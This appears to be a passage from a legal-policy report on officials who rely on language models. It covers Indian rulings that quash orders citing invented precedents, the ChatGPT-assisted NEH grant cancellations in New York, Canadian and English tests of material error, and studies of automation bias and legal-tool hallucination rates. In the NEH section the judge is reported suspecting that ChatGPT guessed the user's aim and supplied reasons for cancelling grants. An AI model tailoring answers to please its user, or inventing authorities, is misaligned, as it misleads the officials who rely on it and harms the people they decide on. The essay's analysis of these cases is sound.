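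Supreme Court Observer also points to a gap in the Court's draft AI regulations, published in June 2026. The regulations apply to courts, tribunals and statutory commissions and provide committees to supervise them, but name no supervisor for officers who decide cases inside a government department.

The Court sent Essel's case back to the tribunal that had made the mistake, but it ordered a different officer of the same rank to decide Gadiya's case. Datta gave no reason for the difference. But he let the appointing authority consider action against the first officer in Gadiya's case, who could hardly have reconsidered it with an open mind while facing discipline over it.

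The real cases cited for the wrong ratio will cause trouble later. Officers misread judgments long before they had language models, and a court would normally ask whether the misreading affected the result. Datta wrote that these misreadings appeared to be AI hallucinations. If a model's misreading is fatal and a person's is not, a court has to find out whether a model or a person misread the judgment, and it can rarely tell from the order. Gadiya's penalty also rested on cases that do not exist, so the Court did not have to decide whether misreading a real case is fatal by itself.

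### Rulings after September

On 11 August 2026, forty days after the *Pooja Ramesh Singh* ruling, a customs commissioner signed an order against Quanta Logistics that cited two Supreme Court judgments the company could not find in any database. The company challenged the order in the Bombay High Court, relying on *Gadiya*. Joshi's *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* (2026) reports that the department agreed to start again and the judges cancelled the order by consent. Sakal's *AI Hallucination* (2026), a Marathi news report, adds that the company had asked the commissioner for copies of the judgments on 1 September and received none. The judges gave the department eight weeks to decide again and made no finding that anyone had used AI.

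A Telangana case is less clear. Justice Shravan Kumar of the Telangana High Court suspended an order by the collector (the chief administrator) of Jangaon district cancelling a landowner's passbook, the official record of his title, for about ten acres. The landowner said that the collector had relied solely on AI without examining the land records. The judge complained that orders issued in this way use "vague and incomprehensible words", and summoned the collector to explain in person on 15 December how he had made this one. ETV Bharat's *Telangana HC Raps Jangaon Collector For Issuing Orders With AI's Help* (2026), published on 3 December, mentions no invented precedents. Vague wording is weak evidence of AI, since the officers in the older cases on mechanical orders wrote vaguely without it, so asking the collector is a reasonable way to find out whether he relied on it.

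### Errors that survived the first appeal

The false authorities in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, *Gadiya* and *Faiz Enterprise* all survived a first appeal. The Supreme Court of India remarked in July that courts trust lawyers to cite real precedents, and that verifying every one would be a great hardship. This does not explain the case before it, in which no lawyer had cited the judgments. The appeal tribunal trusted the lower tribunal and repeated the list of six references in its own judgment, which made them look more reliable.

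Aggarwal and colleagues, who research Indian regulators, note that the lawyers on both sides missed the false citations too. They blame heavy workloads and a poor understanding of what language models do. Datta does not mention whether anyone questioned the citations before the Gujarat High Court. In *Faiz Enterprise* the appeal went to another officer of the same tax administration, who did not object to the false citations either.

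The way appeals work probably helps invented precedents survive. The losing party argues that the result is wrong, and the appeal body asks whether the facts and the law support it. If a cited proposition sounds plausible, neither has much reason to look up the judgment. Three cases can't show how often this happens, because an error caught on a first appeal seldom reaches the Supreme Court or the newspapers. But they do show that an officer can't rely on an appeal to catch what he hasn't checked.

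### May an official use a language model at all?

If SRO India means that an officer needs statutory permission to draft with AI, it conflicts with the remarks on AI in *Gadiya*. Datta wrote that nobody could deny the use of AI as an assistive tool to speed up decisions, and that it "may well serve as training wheels" but must not be in control. The Gujarat judges in *Faiz Enterprise* backed instructions that assume officers will use AI.

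Requiring permission has some logic, because a public officer has only the powers that a statute gives him, and GST law lets an officer issue notices without mentioning software. But statutes seldom mention typists, calculators or legal databases either, and courts normally take a power to include the ordinary means of using it. In the Kansas City case of 1936, Hughes treated subordinates' work on the evidence as practical administration that needed no special permission.

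*Gadiya* does not quite settle the matter, because Datta introduced his remarks as a comment and nobody had argued that customs law forbade the tool. Still, the better reading of *SRO India* is that the judges set aside the notice because the officer had not examined the case. The only specific condition they set for a new notice was an independent examination of the facts. If they had objected to the tool itself, they would probably have told the department not to use it again.

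That reading treats the model somewhat like a member of staff, who may prepare a decision but not make it. A model can do, to some extent, each task that the older cases leave to staff. The Andhra Pradesh judge in the Vijayawada case took a similar view. According to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*, he thought AI tools could help organise and summarise information but lacked judicial reasoning, moral judgment and an understanding of context.

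The analogy does not justify letting the model decide. The civil servants in *Carltona* worked under a minister who answered to Parliament, and the Gujarat probationer could explain to the court what he had done. Nobody can discipline a model or ask it to swear an affidavit. A government needs a statute that says so before it can let a program decide on its own, such as the one Justice Kerr cited in *Pintarich*.

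The comparison between a model and a clerk also weakens when it comes to trust. An official who receives a draft from an experienced clerk can reasonably assume that the clerk has seen the judgments in it, because inventing a case is fraud and few clerks do it. A model's citation gives no such assurance. A clerk who is asked for the source can fetch it, but a model without access to a legal database only produces more text of the same kind. An official may therefore take a clerk's word for things that he must look up when a model supplies them.

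Comparing the tool with staff works against the officer on the question of bias. The stockyards order was set aside in 1938 because the Bureau of Animal Industry had both prosecuted the case and written the findings. The tool in SRO India offered to strengthen the accusation and then to write the decision, including a rebuttal of defences that the company had not yet raised. A one-sided notice is normal, since the department is making its case, but an order drafted in the same session would have the same fault as the Bureau's findings.

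So an officer needs no special permission to draft with an AI model, but he has to check the draft more than he would a good clerk's.

### Should one false precedent be enough?

The tribunal decided Essel's case again on 24 August 2026, almost two years after its first order, and reached the same result. The Free Press Journal's *NCLT Orders CIRP Against Essel Infraprojects Over ₹87.43-Crore Default* (2026) reports that the members applied the Contract Act's law on guarantees, found no document in which the bank had released Essel, and relied on clause 8. Essel had argued that the bank took a fresh guarantee from another group company in place of its own, but the members found that a 2017 letter asking for that guarantee did not cancel the old one. Insolvency Tracker's *NCLT go-ahead to insolvency process against Subhash Chandra firm Essel Infraprojects* reports that they also found the bank's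 petition was filed in time.

This is the only one of the 2026 remands with a known result, and it appears to have been wasted, since the appeal tribunal had pointed to the same clause a year earlier. The bank had cited none of the fake judgments, but it bore the delay on a petition it had filed in 2023 over a 2019 default. Essel, however, got an order whose reasons it could check, which it had not had before.

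Mondaq's *AI-Hallucinated Precedents And The Integrity Of Adjudication In India* (2026) defends the strict rule on the ground that a court cannot assume the conclusion would have been the same without the fabricated precedent. This is true of many orders, because the invented case may have removed a doubt the judge began with, and nobody can reconstruct that afterwards. But if an order contains a sufficient ground that does not depend on the false precedent, a court can see this by reading the order.

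Deterrence is a better argument for the strict rule. False citations are hard to notice, and an officer under pressure may think nobody will check them. Under the strict rule, the losing party has a strong reason to check, because finding one invented judgment wins a new decision. The winning party does too, because an order in its favour is unsafe until somebody has checked the citations. If the bank's lawyers had looked up the six judgments in 2024, they could have told the tribunal at once and perhaps saved most of the two years. Under a test of material error, they could have left the citations unchecked and argued later that any false ones made no difference.

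The deterrent should be strongest for government departments, which lose the order when their own officer is at fault. In Gujarat the tax department issued instructions five days after the judges first raised the matter, and the officer had completed a training course two days later. The Quanta order, written the month after the July ruling, shows that a Supreme Court judgment does not change office habits in six weeks. It would be unfair to expect that, and one order is little evidence of how often such errors occur. The deterrent is weaker in disputes between private parties, because a tribunal member who cites an invented case loses nothing when the bank has to start again.

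The rule will also cancel correct decisions. Nobody knows whether Gadiya misdeclared his diamonds, but if he did, the state must now prove it again. Tax statutes set deadlines for notices and orders, so if a court cancels a correct demand late, the state may be unable to issue it again unless the statute or the court allows more time. The rule can also reward a party who notices a fake citation early but raises it only after losing the appeal on other grounds. There is no sign that Singh's lawyers did this. Courts could discourage it by asking when a party first knew about the fake citation.

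A narrower rule would avoid some of these drawbacks. A court would cancel any order that cites an invented precedent, unless the rest of the order gives a sufficient ground that the losing party had a chance to answer. Later explanations would not count. The appeal tribunal's ruling on Essel might well have survived because of clause 8. The loans addition in the KMG Wires assessment would not have, since the company never had notice of it. Courts would still cancel nearly every order like those they cancelled in 2025 and 2026, because few of the officers had answered the other side's case without relying on invented precedents. However, lawyers would argue about what counts as a sufficient ground, which the July rule avoids.

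The remaining objection is that strict invalidity will teach officers to hide their use of AI. The risk is real, but it comes mainly from the broad reading of SRO India, under which using the tool is itself the fault. An officer who believes that will delete the suggestions at the end of the draft, and no court will learn how he prepared the notice. The July rule gives officers less reason to hide their use of AI, because one who has looked up every judgment can admit to using a model without endangering his order. They would have even less reason if courts stopped asking where a false precedent came from. In the Quanta case, the department could not produce the two judgments, and the court set aside the order without proof that a machine had written them.

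## Language models in official decisions outside India, 2023 to 2026

Indian judges have mostly had to infer from the text of an order that an officer used a language model. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York had the request an official typed into ChatGPT, the spreadsheet of answers, and his sworn testimony about what he did with them. Her judgment is probably the most detailed account any court has given of officials deciding with a chatbot. Nobody in that case cited an invented precedent. If an official decision did cite one, American, English and Canadian courts would each apply their own test of whether the error was serious enough to cancel the decision, and those tests are more forgiving than India's.

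### Choosing which grants to cancel

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, pays for research, books, archives and museum projects. Congress gave its chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson normally has to wait for the recommendation of a council that includes 26 private citizens. Outside experts and staff review each application before the council does. The NEH almost never cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancellations, all involving grantees who had broken the terms.

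In early April 2025 more than 1,400 grantees of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) received notices cancelling grants worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes the events that led to the cancellations. In January President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with DEI and related subjects. In March two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the President had set up to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or reviewed a humanities project before.

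Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants". He then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated not applicable, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with yes or no and to use fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh read none of the grant applications.

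Many of the answers were absurd. ChatGPT's output was "yes" for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the ground that it would give insight into Jewish thought. It was also "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. The reason given restated the project's description and ended in "#DEI". A series of discussions about Chinese American veterans counted as DEI, but a reading programme for veterans in West Texas did not.

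The judge suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. This is a guess, though it resembles Naboulsi's finding that models fabricate more when asked for citations. The wording of the request probably explains at least as much. A careful clerk who was given no definition and asked whether each project related "at all" to diversity would also say yes to a great many humanities projects.

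Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into the lists of grants to cancel and sent them to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. McDonald did not know that a chatbot had written them, and later testified that he did not think AI was a suitable way to pick grants for cancellation. But he saw that some of the reasons failed. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that if a stated reason showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the grant. In the same email he accepted that the decision belonged to Fox and Cavanaugh, who rejected his recommendation. Only about 40 of the Biden-era grants survived.

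Fox sent the notices himself, from an address outside the NEH. They ended with McDonald's name as a typed signature, but he had not typed it. One standard version gave the agency's new priorities and the President's agenda as the reason, and did not mention ChatGPT or anything specific to the grant.

### What the judge decided about the grants

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. DOGE had no power to cancel NEH grants, because no statute authorised it to and the President's orders made it only an adviser. The cancellations breached the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because officials had chosen which grants to cancel based on ideas they disliked. They also breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because officials had treated race, religion and sex as reasons to cancel.

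She called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf". The police commissioner in *Gordhandas Bhanji* had at least written his own letter.

The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious because officials had cancelled grants en masse without considering the specifics of each one, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. McMahon did not decide this claim, so the case is not a precedent on arbitrariness. Interim orders of the US Supreme Court in 2025 suggested that some claims of that kind about cancelled grants belong in a different court, and the plaintiffs had already won everything the claim could give them. The facts would fit *State Farm* easily, since an agency that reads only a short description of a project has failed to consider nearly everything about it, but no court has yet said so.

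The government argued that any judgment about the grants' viewpoint was ChatGPT's, not its own. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the government also said the exchange with ChatGPT merely provided context. McMahon answered that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes her calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She also compared the argument to a comedian's character who used to say that the devil made her do it.

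Her general rule is that AI-generated classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes when the government adopts them in an official action. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view of the analyst's report in *Vavilov*. The rule also seems right for ordinary administrative law, where an official who signs a model's text should have to defend it as his own.

The use of AI made no difference to whether DOGE had the power to cancel the grants, because it would have had no more authority if Fox had sorted them by hand. Some of the cancelled grants had no DEI label. But ChatGPT's output was among the strongest evidence on equal protection, because it gave a short written reason for each grant, and many of those reasons mentioned only a race, a religion or women. Officials do not usually write down that they cancelled a grant because it concerns Black history, and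 Ascher calls this kind of evidence extremely rare in constitutional cases.

Better checking would not have made the cancellations lawful. McMahon held that it did not matter whether a grant had anything to do with DEI, because officials had treated the label as a ground for cancelling. Even if NEH staff had checked and corrected all of ChatGPT's answers, people with no power to cancel grants would still have cancelled the remaining ones, on a ground that conflicts with the statute, in which Congress told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures.

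### How the evidence came out

The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. None showed who had chosen the grants or how, and none mentioned a chatbot. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record and let the plaintiffs look for more. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson testified under oath.

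In 2025, the same judge temporarily blocked the cancellations on free-speech grounds, but found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. Once she had the emails and testimony, she ruled for them on that point without a trial.

Under the 1941 *Morgan* ruling, officials rarely have to explain how they reached a decision. McMahon relied on the census case, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, in which the Supreme Court had allowed a search beyond the official record because the record did not reflect how the agency had really decided. Few people will get as far as such a search. The plaintiffs in McMahon's case included four national associations challenging a single operation that affected 1,400 grants. A Canadian visa applicant who suspects that Chinook, the immigration department's spreadsheet tool, left something out has the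 same problem of proof and far fewer resources.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and permanently barred it from cancelling the same grants on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay anything, and the NEH may still act against individual grants for lawful reasons. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the agency has begun restoring the grants.

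### A Canadian refusal with a disclaimer

In March 2026 the Toronto Star reported that Canada's immigration department had refused an applicant in a letter that included a disclaimer about generative AI. The department said an officer had verified all the generated content, and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the newspaper's view that this was probably the department's first mention of generative AI in a refusal. The applicant's lawyer said the AI had "hallucinated my client's job description", and that he would love to see what the officer saw.

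No court ruled on this refusal. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that the department reopened the file of a Dr Adé, apparently the same applicant, after her lawyer asked it to reconsider. Nobody has established that a model invented the job duties, and an officer could have copied them from another applicant's file.

If the lawyer is right, the statement that an officer had verified the content proves little. Either the officer did not compare the duties with the application, or he compared them and missed the difference. In 1936, Chief Justice Hughes refused to treat such an assurance as proof, and a printed disclaimer deserves no more trust. The disclaimer was still useful because, unlike the applicants who complained about Chinook, this lawyer knew that a model had produced some of the text.

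Under Canadian law, an applicant refused because of invented job duties may not need to prove anything about the model. Law360 Canada treats *Haghshenas*, the 2023 Chinook ruling, as still the leading authority, and takes its central question to be whether a human officer made the decision. The department would win on that question, because an officer did refuse the application. But officers must also deal with the central evidence, and the International Bar Association says no tool can take over that duty.

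The Federal Court of Canada enforced this duty in a case that did not involve AI. An officer refused two related applications partly because he misread a business plan, which said the business would hire full-time employees. The judge held the decision unreasonable and sent the applications to a different officer. An applicant whose refusal was based on a job wrongly attributed to her would have at least as strong a case.

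In *Bista* (2026), a visa officer listed the relevant factors and then stated, without explaining why, that a student from Nepal had not satisfied him. Canada's Federal Court sent the case back and, as Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports, would not accept reasons offered by the minister's lawyer in place of the officer's. If an officer signs a refusal that a model drafted badly, the department's lawyers can't supply better reasons in court.

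In 2025 a British tax judge made a more useful disclosure about his use of AI, from which a losing party could see which step to examine. In *VP Evans v HMRC*, Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal decided a dispute about the disclosure of documents. He explained that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers, had checked the summaries himself, and had not used it for legal research. He thought the case suited the tool because it was a procedural question that he could decide on paper, without judging anyone's honesty.

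### When an error is serious enough

None of these cases required a court to decide whether one invented precedent invalidates an otherwise sound order. In India, since July 2026, it does so automatically. Courts in the United States, England and Canada would ask whether the error mattered, though in different ways.

Judges in the United States set aside arbitrary agency action under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act also requires them to take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error", so a harmless mistake does not invalidate a decision. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), about defective notices to people claiming veterans' benefits, the Supreme Court held that the challenger normally has to show that the error caused harm. The harmless-error rule conflicts to some extent with *Chenery*, under which a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave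 at the time, because a judge who calls an error harmless may be relying on his own reasons for the result.

The Supreme Court returned to this conflict in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration had told makers of flavoured vaping liquids that their marketing plans would be important, then refused their applications without evaluating them. The court of appeals declined to treat this failure as harmless, and the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the question under a broader approach. An official who relies on a model's summary that omits a document is in a similar position, so an American court might well ask whether the missing document would have helped.

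English law favours the government more. Courts used to refuse a remedy only if the official would inevitably have reached the same decision. In 2015 Parliament lowered that standard by adding section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. The High Court must now refuse relief if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the conduct complained of. A judge can depart from this rule only for reasons of exceptional public interest.

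The judge has to predict what the official would have done, and the Court of Appeal warned in 2020 that judges who do this may end up deciding the merits themselves. English judges have put the burden on the public authority, and they are sceptical when an official testifies that he would have made the same decision. But they can consider such evidence, which an Indian court would refuse to do.

Canadian courts focus on the reasons given for a decision. Under *Vavilov*, the challenger must show a flaw "sufficiently central or significant" to make the decision unreasonable. Judges mostly avoid predicting whether the result would have been the same without the flaw. In the case about the business plan, the Federal Court said it was not its role to speculate whether the officer would have reached the same result if he had read the plan correctly. However, *Vavilov* lets a court decline to send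 a case back if only one result is possible.

Canadian judges are more willing to predict what an official would have decided when the complaint is about an unfair procedure. Singh (2026), in *Federal Court upholds immigration admissibility referral despite procedural fairness breach*, reports a case in which the department had treated the applicants unfairly, but the court found that the submissions they wanted to make would not have changed the result. The two approaches are partly compatible, because a judge can read a proposed submission and see whether it adds anything, but can't easily tell how an officer would have weighed evidence the officer had misunderstood.

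### Ten authorities, one invented

In an invented example, an official refuses to renew a haulage company's licence because the company cannot produce the vehicle maintenance records the law required it to keep. The company replies that a fire destroyed them. The official researches the law with a language model and cites ten court judgments in his order. Nine are genuine and support the refusal, and one does not exist.

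How much this matters depends on what the invented judgment was cited for. If all ten judgments hold that an operator who cannot produce its records has broken the rule whatever the cause, the invented one is a duplicate. If the nine genuine judgments hold only that missing records justify a refusal, the invented one may be the only authority for saying that a fire is no excuse. The nine would then still support the result, but nothing genuine in the order would answer the company's argument.

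These are predictions, since the courts' rulings on material error concern older kinds of mistake.

| Where the case is heard | The invented judgment duplicates nine genuine ones | The invented judgment is the only answer to the fire argument |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The refusal stands, because the error is harmless | The court sends the case back if the official could have excused the company, but may uphold the refusal if the statute leaves no choice |
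| England | The court must refuse a remedy, barring exceptional public interest | The court cancels the refusal unless genuine law makes the same outcome highly likely |
| Canada | The refusal stands, because the flaw is minor | The refusal is unreasonable and goes back, unless only one result is possible |
| India | The court cancels the refusal and sends it back | The court cancels the refusal and sends it back |

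If the invented judgment only duplicates the nine genuine ones in the order, an American court can easily uphold the order under *Chenery*, because the official relied on the genuine judgments too. If the invented judgment was his only answer to the argument that the records were lost in a fire, he gave no valid ground for rejecting that argument. The court must then send the case back if the statute gave him discretion to excuse lost records, because only he can exercise it. If the statute makes no allowance for fires, the court can say so itself.

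In England, much depends on how the company frames its complaint. If it complains only that the official cited a false judgment, the judge imagines the same order without that citation. He may then look for genuine authority on fires, and the company loses if he finds some. If it complains that the official signed a model's draft without considering the fire at all, the judge has to imagine what an official who did consider it would have decided. That is much harder to predict, particularly if the official had discretion, so a well-advised company would make both complaints.

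The Canadian judge has to guess the least, because the order and the company's letter show that the official gave no valid answer to the company's main argument, the fire. He rejected it by citing a judgment that does not exist. This approach comes close to the narrower rule that would suit India, under which a judge would also check whether the rest of the order contains a sufficient ground.

The Indian court does not need to know why any of the ten judgments was cited, which avoids a good deal of argument. But the benefit seems small when the invented judgment duplicates another, because the official deletes one line and issues the same refusal a few weeks later.

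The company's argument in the duplicate case is stronger than the American, English and Canadian tests allow. If the official had opened all ten judgments, he would have found that one was missing. So he probably opened none of them, or stopped before he reached the false one, and either is non-application of mind. An American, English or Canadian judge could read the nine genuine judgments and reply that the order describes them correctly, but the judge would then have done the official's research, as Justice Tilhari did in the Vijayawada case.

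Whether this is acceptable depends on how often it would happen. If most officials check their citations and only occasionally miss a false one, cancelling sound decisions would be wasteful. If officials routinely sign what a model gives them, they lose under all three foreign tests only when something the model invented concerns the point that matters.

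## Studies of whether officials check machine output, 2019 to 2026

Officials who sign model output without checking it seldom admit it, so it is hard to count directly how often this happens. Researchers have instead run experiments in which they give people advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and see who notices. They have also measured how many errors the tools make, and so how many a reviewer has to catch. A few governments have evaluated tools in use, and a French lawyer keeps a list of court cases in which somebody failed to check the output.

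### Advice from an algorithm

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence they had, and were told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. This was true of the members of the public in the first two experiments and the 1,345 civil servants in the third.

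Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no evidence of automation bias, which they measured as greater deference to an algorithm than to a human expert. Someone who accepts advice from both without checking it would show no bias on this measure.

In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow the advice, whatever its source, when it predicted low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which public authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert. If so, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

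*‘Just like I thought’* reports a separate experiment that tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. This is reassuring when a model recommends something an officer doubts, but less so for citations. An official often looks for authority after forming a view, so a false precedent seems to confirm it. The three invented judgments in the KMG Wires assessment all supported what the assessing officer was doing.

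In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how criminal defendants and borrowers would behave, with the help of a risk score. The participants could not judge how accurate the score was, and did not rely on it more when it was right. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. He concluded from the research that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies give false reassurance, since an agency can adopt a faulty tool and point to the person supervising it. He wanted agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

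Most of the research Green could draw on concerned scores and predictions. A reviewer can't look up whether a borrower's risk score is right, because no one knows yet whether the borrower will default. But he can look up a court judgment, so failing to catch an invented one is stronger evidence of low effort than of low ability.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model advice on 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. They help people apply for food stamps and do not decide the applications, but they need to know the same rules as the officials who do. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, including one on whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends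 on the client's age and disability.

Thirty-one caseworkers answered unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so they could vary the number of wrong ones from none to 21.

| Share of suggestions that were correct | Number of caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
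| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even poor advice helped on average because the questions, which were built around common errors in real food-stamp cases, were hard. But wrong suggestions lowered accuracy substantially, most of all on the questions that the unaided group found easiest, where they cut it by two thirds. Many of the caseworkers who got these questions wrong would probably have got them right without the chatbot, which is the kind of automation bias that matters for official decisions.

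The caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of the hard questions right, compared with 22% for the unaided group. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and treat it as a problem for anyone introducing such a tool. The caseworkers trusted the chatbot both too much and too little, probably because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. A court applying the older cases would not object to a caseworker who considered correct advice and rejected it, since she used her own judgment, but her client would still get the wrong answer.

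The researchers asked participants not to use Google or any other outside help, so the experiment measures whether caseworkers notice an error from what they already know. An officer with a legal database can do better if he opens it, but he may not. Only 63% of the participants passed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept the others in the main results because they thought divided attention was closer to real working conditions.

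The chatbot that inspired the experiment got 85% of the study's questions right, so the third row of the table is the most realistic. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports an average improvement of 40% from the same evaluation, which appears to be the 21-point rise as a proportion of the unaided score. Nava, which developed the chatbot, also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in their ordinary work, during which use of the chatbot tended to decline.

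### Unemployment claims in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studies officials who decide benefit claims in Colorado. These adjudicators have to find out whether a worker lost a job through no fault of their own, and if the worker and the employer disagree, they send both of them further questions. The researchers trained models on the state's past claims to suggest topics, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift, and to draft the questions. An adjudicator could edit the draft, delete questions or add new ones.

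They then ran a randomised trial on real past claims, in which quality reviewers assessed questions from the model alone, from adjudicators using it and from adjudicators working unaided. The tool's questions were substantially better than those in the historical files, and the adjudicators rated it highly. In the trial, it did not beat the unaided adjudicators on quality or speed, though it may have reduced the differences between adjudicators.

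For both results to hold, the unaided adjudicators must also have done better in the trial than their colleagues had in the past. They may have had more time, or taken more care because they knew that somebody would assess their work. This is a reason to be cautious about every experiment of this kind. People in a trial are probably near their best, so the caseworkers' scores may overstate how well a tired official does on the fortieth file of the week.

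The trial provides narrower evidence about checking, because the researchers did not plant errors for the adjudicators to find. A badly chosen question also does less harm than an invented precedent, since the worker can answer it.

### Explanations, warnings and answering first

In the experiment with Dutch police officers, explanations of the recommendations made no difference to how far the officers trusted them, although explanations are an obvious way to help a reviewer. A language model's explanation has the further weakness that the model generates it in the same way as the answer, as ChatGPT did with its reasons for labelling the humanities grants.

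Requiring people to think before they see the advice has worked better, at least in the laboratory. In "To Trust or to Think" (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked members of the public to choose substitute ingredients for meals with an AI adviser. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait, or ask for the advice. People in the second group followed wrong advice less often, but participants liked these measures least, and the measures mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

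A tax office could copy this by requiring officers to record a provisional decision before they see the model's. This would do little to help them check citations, because they would have no provisional view on whether a cited judgment exists.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people searched for information with a chatbot whose first answer was sometimes wrong. Trust in the chatbot helped participants when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Those who rated themselves more familiar with the material also did worse when the chatbot was wrong. The participants were not officials, but a senior officer who feels sure of his field may have the same difficulty.

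The evidence on warnings is weaker. American judges have fined lawyers for invented citations in widely reported rulings. Liu and colleagues found that the number of court filings with such citations kept growing, although many people had predicted that the penalties would deter such filings. This is not a controlled test, since many more people were using language models by the end of the period, and the growth might have been faster without the penalties.

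The choice of tool may matter more than any of these measures. In "AI-Powered Lawyering" (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students realistic legal tasks and let some use a general reasoning model and others a legal tool that searches for sources before it answers. Both groups worked faster than students without AI. Students with the general model submitted work containing some hallucinations, while those with the legal tool had about as many as students without AI. Both groups could check their work before submitting it, so the number of errors left after checking depends a good deal on how many there were at the start.

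### How often legal research tools are wrong

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, tested commercial tools that search a legal database before answering. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it.

The first version of the Stanford study, from May 2024, drew fair criticism because it compared LexisNexis's general research tool with a more specialised product from its rival Thomson Reuters (LawSites, *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to its comparable tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It answered 42% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 33%, while Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and hallucinated on 17% (LawSites, *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's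 AI Hallucinates*, 2024).

These percentages are shares of answers, whereas the 6.57% that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1 is a share of citations and covers only cases that did not exist or had the wrong name attached. Comparing them therefore does not establish that a general chatbot is safer than a legal database. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) criticises studies of legal AI more broadly for appearing slowly, measuring different tasks and each describing particular tools at one moment.

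LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the Stanford figures because the tools have changed since 2024, with LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both releasing new products in 2025. But the article also describes a US appeals court finding errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, one of those new products. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

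In the newest comparison of such products with people, *VLAIR* (October 2025), Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to three legal tools and ChatGPT and compared their answers with those of lawyers. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four products scored within four points of one another. Alexi, one of the vendors, announced through Business Wire that its product scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%.

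This changes the comparison somewhat, because an officer who does his own research will also get things wrong. But the test did not produce a rate of false citations, and the 29% of lawyers' answers that were inaccurate presumably include very few invented judgments. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the largest vendors were missing, so the results do not update the Stanford figures for LexisNexis and Westlaw.

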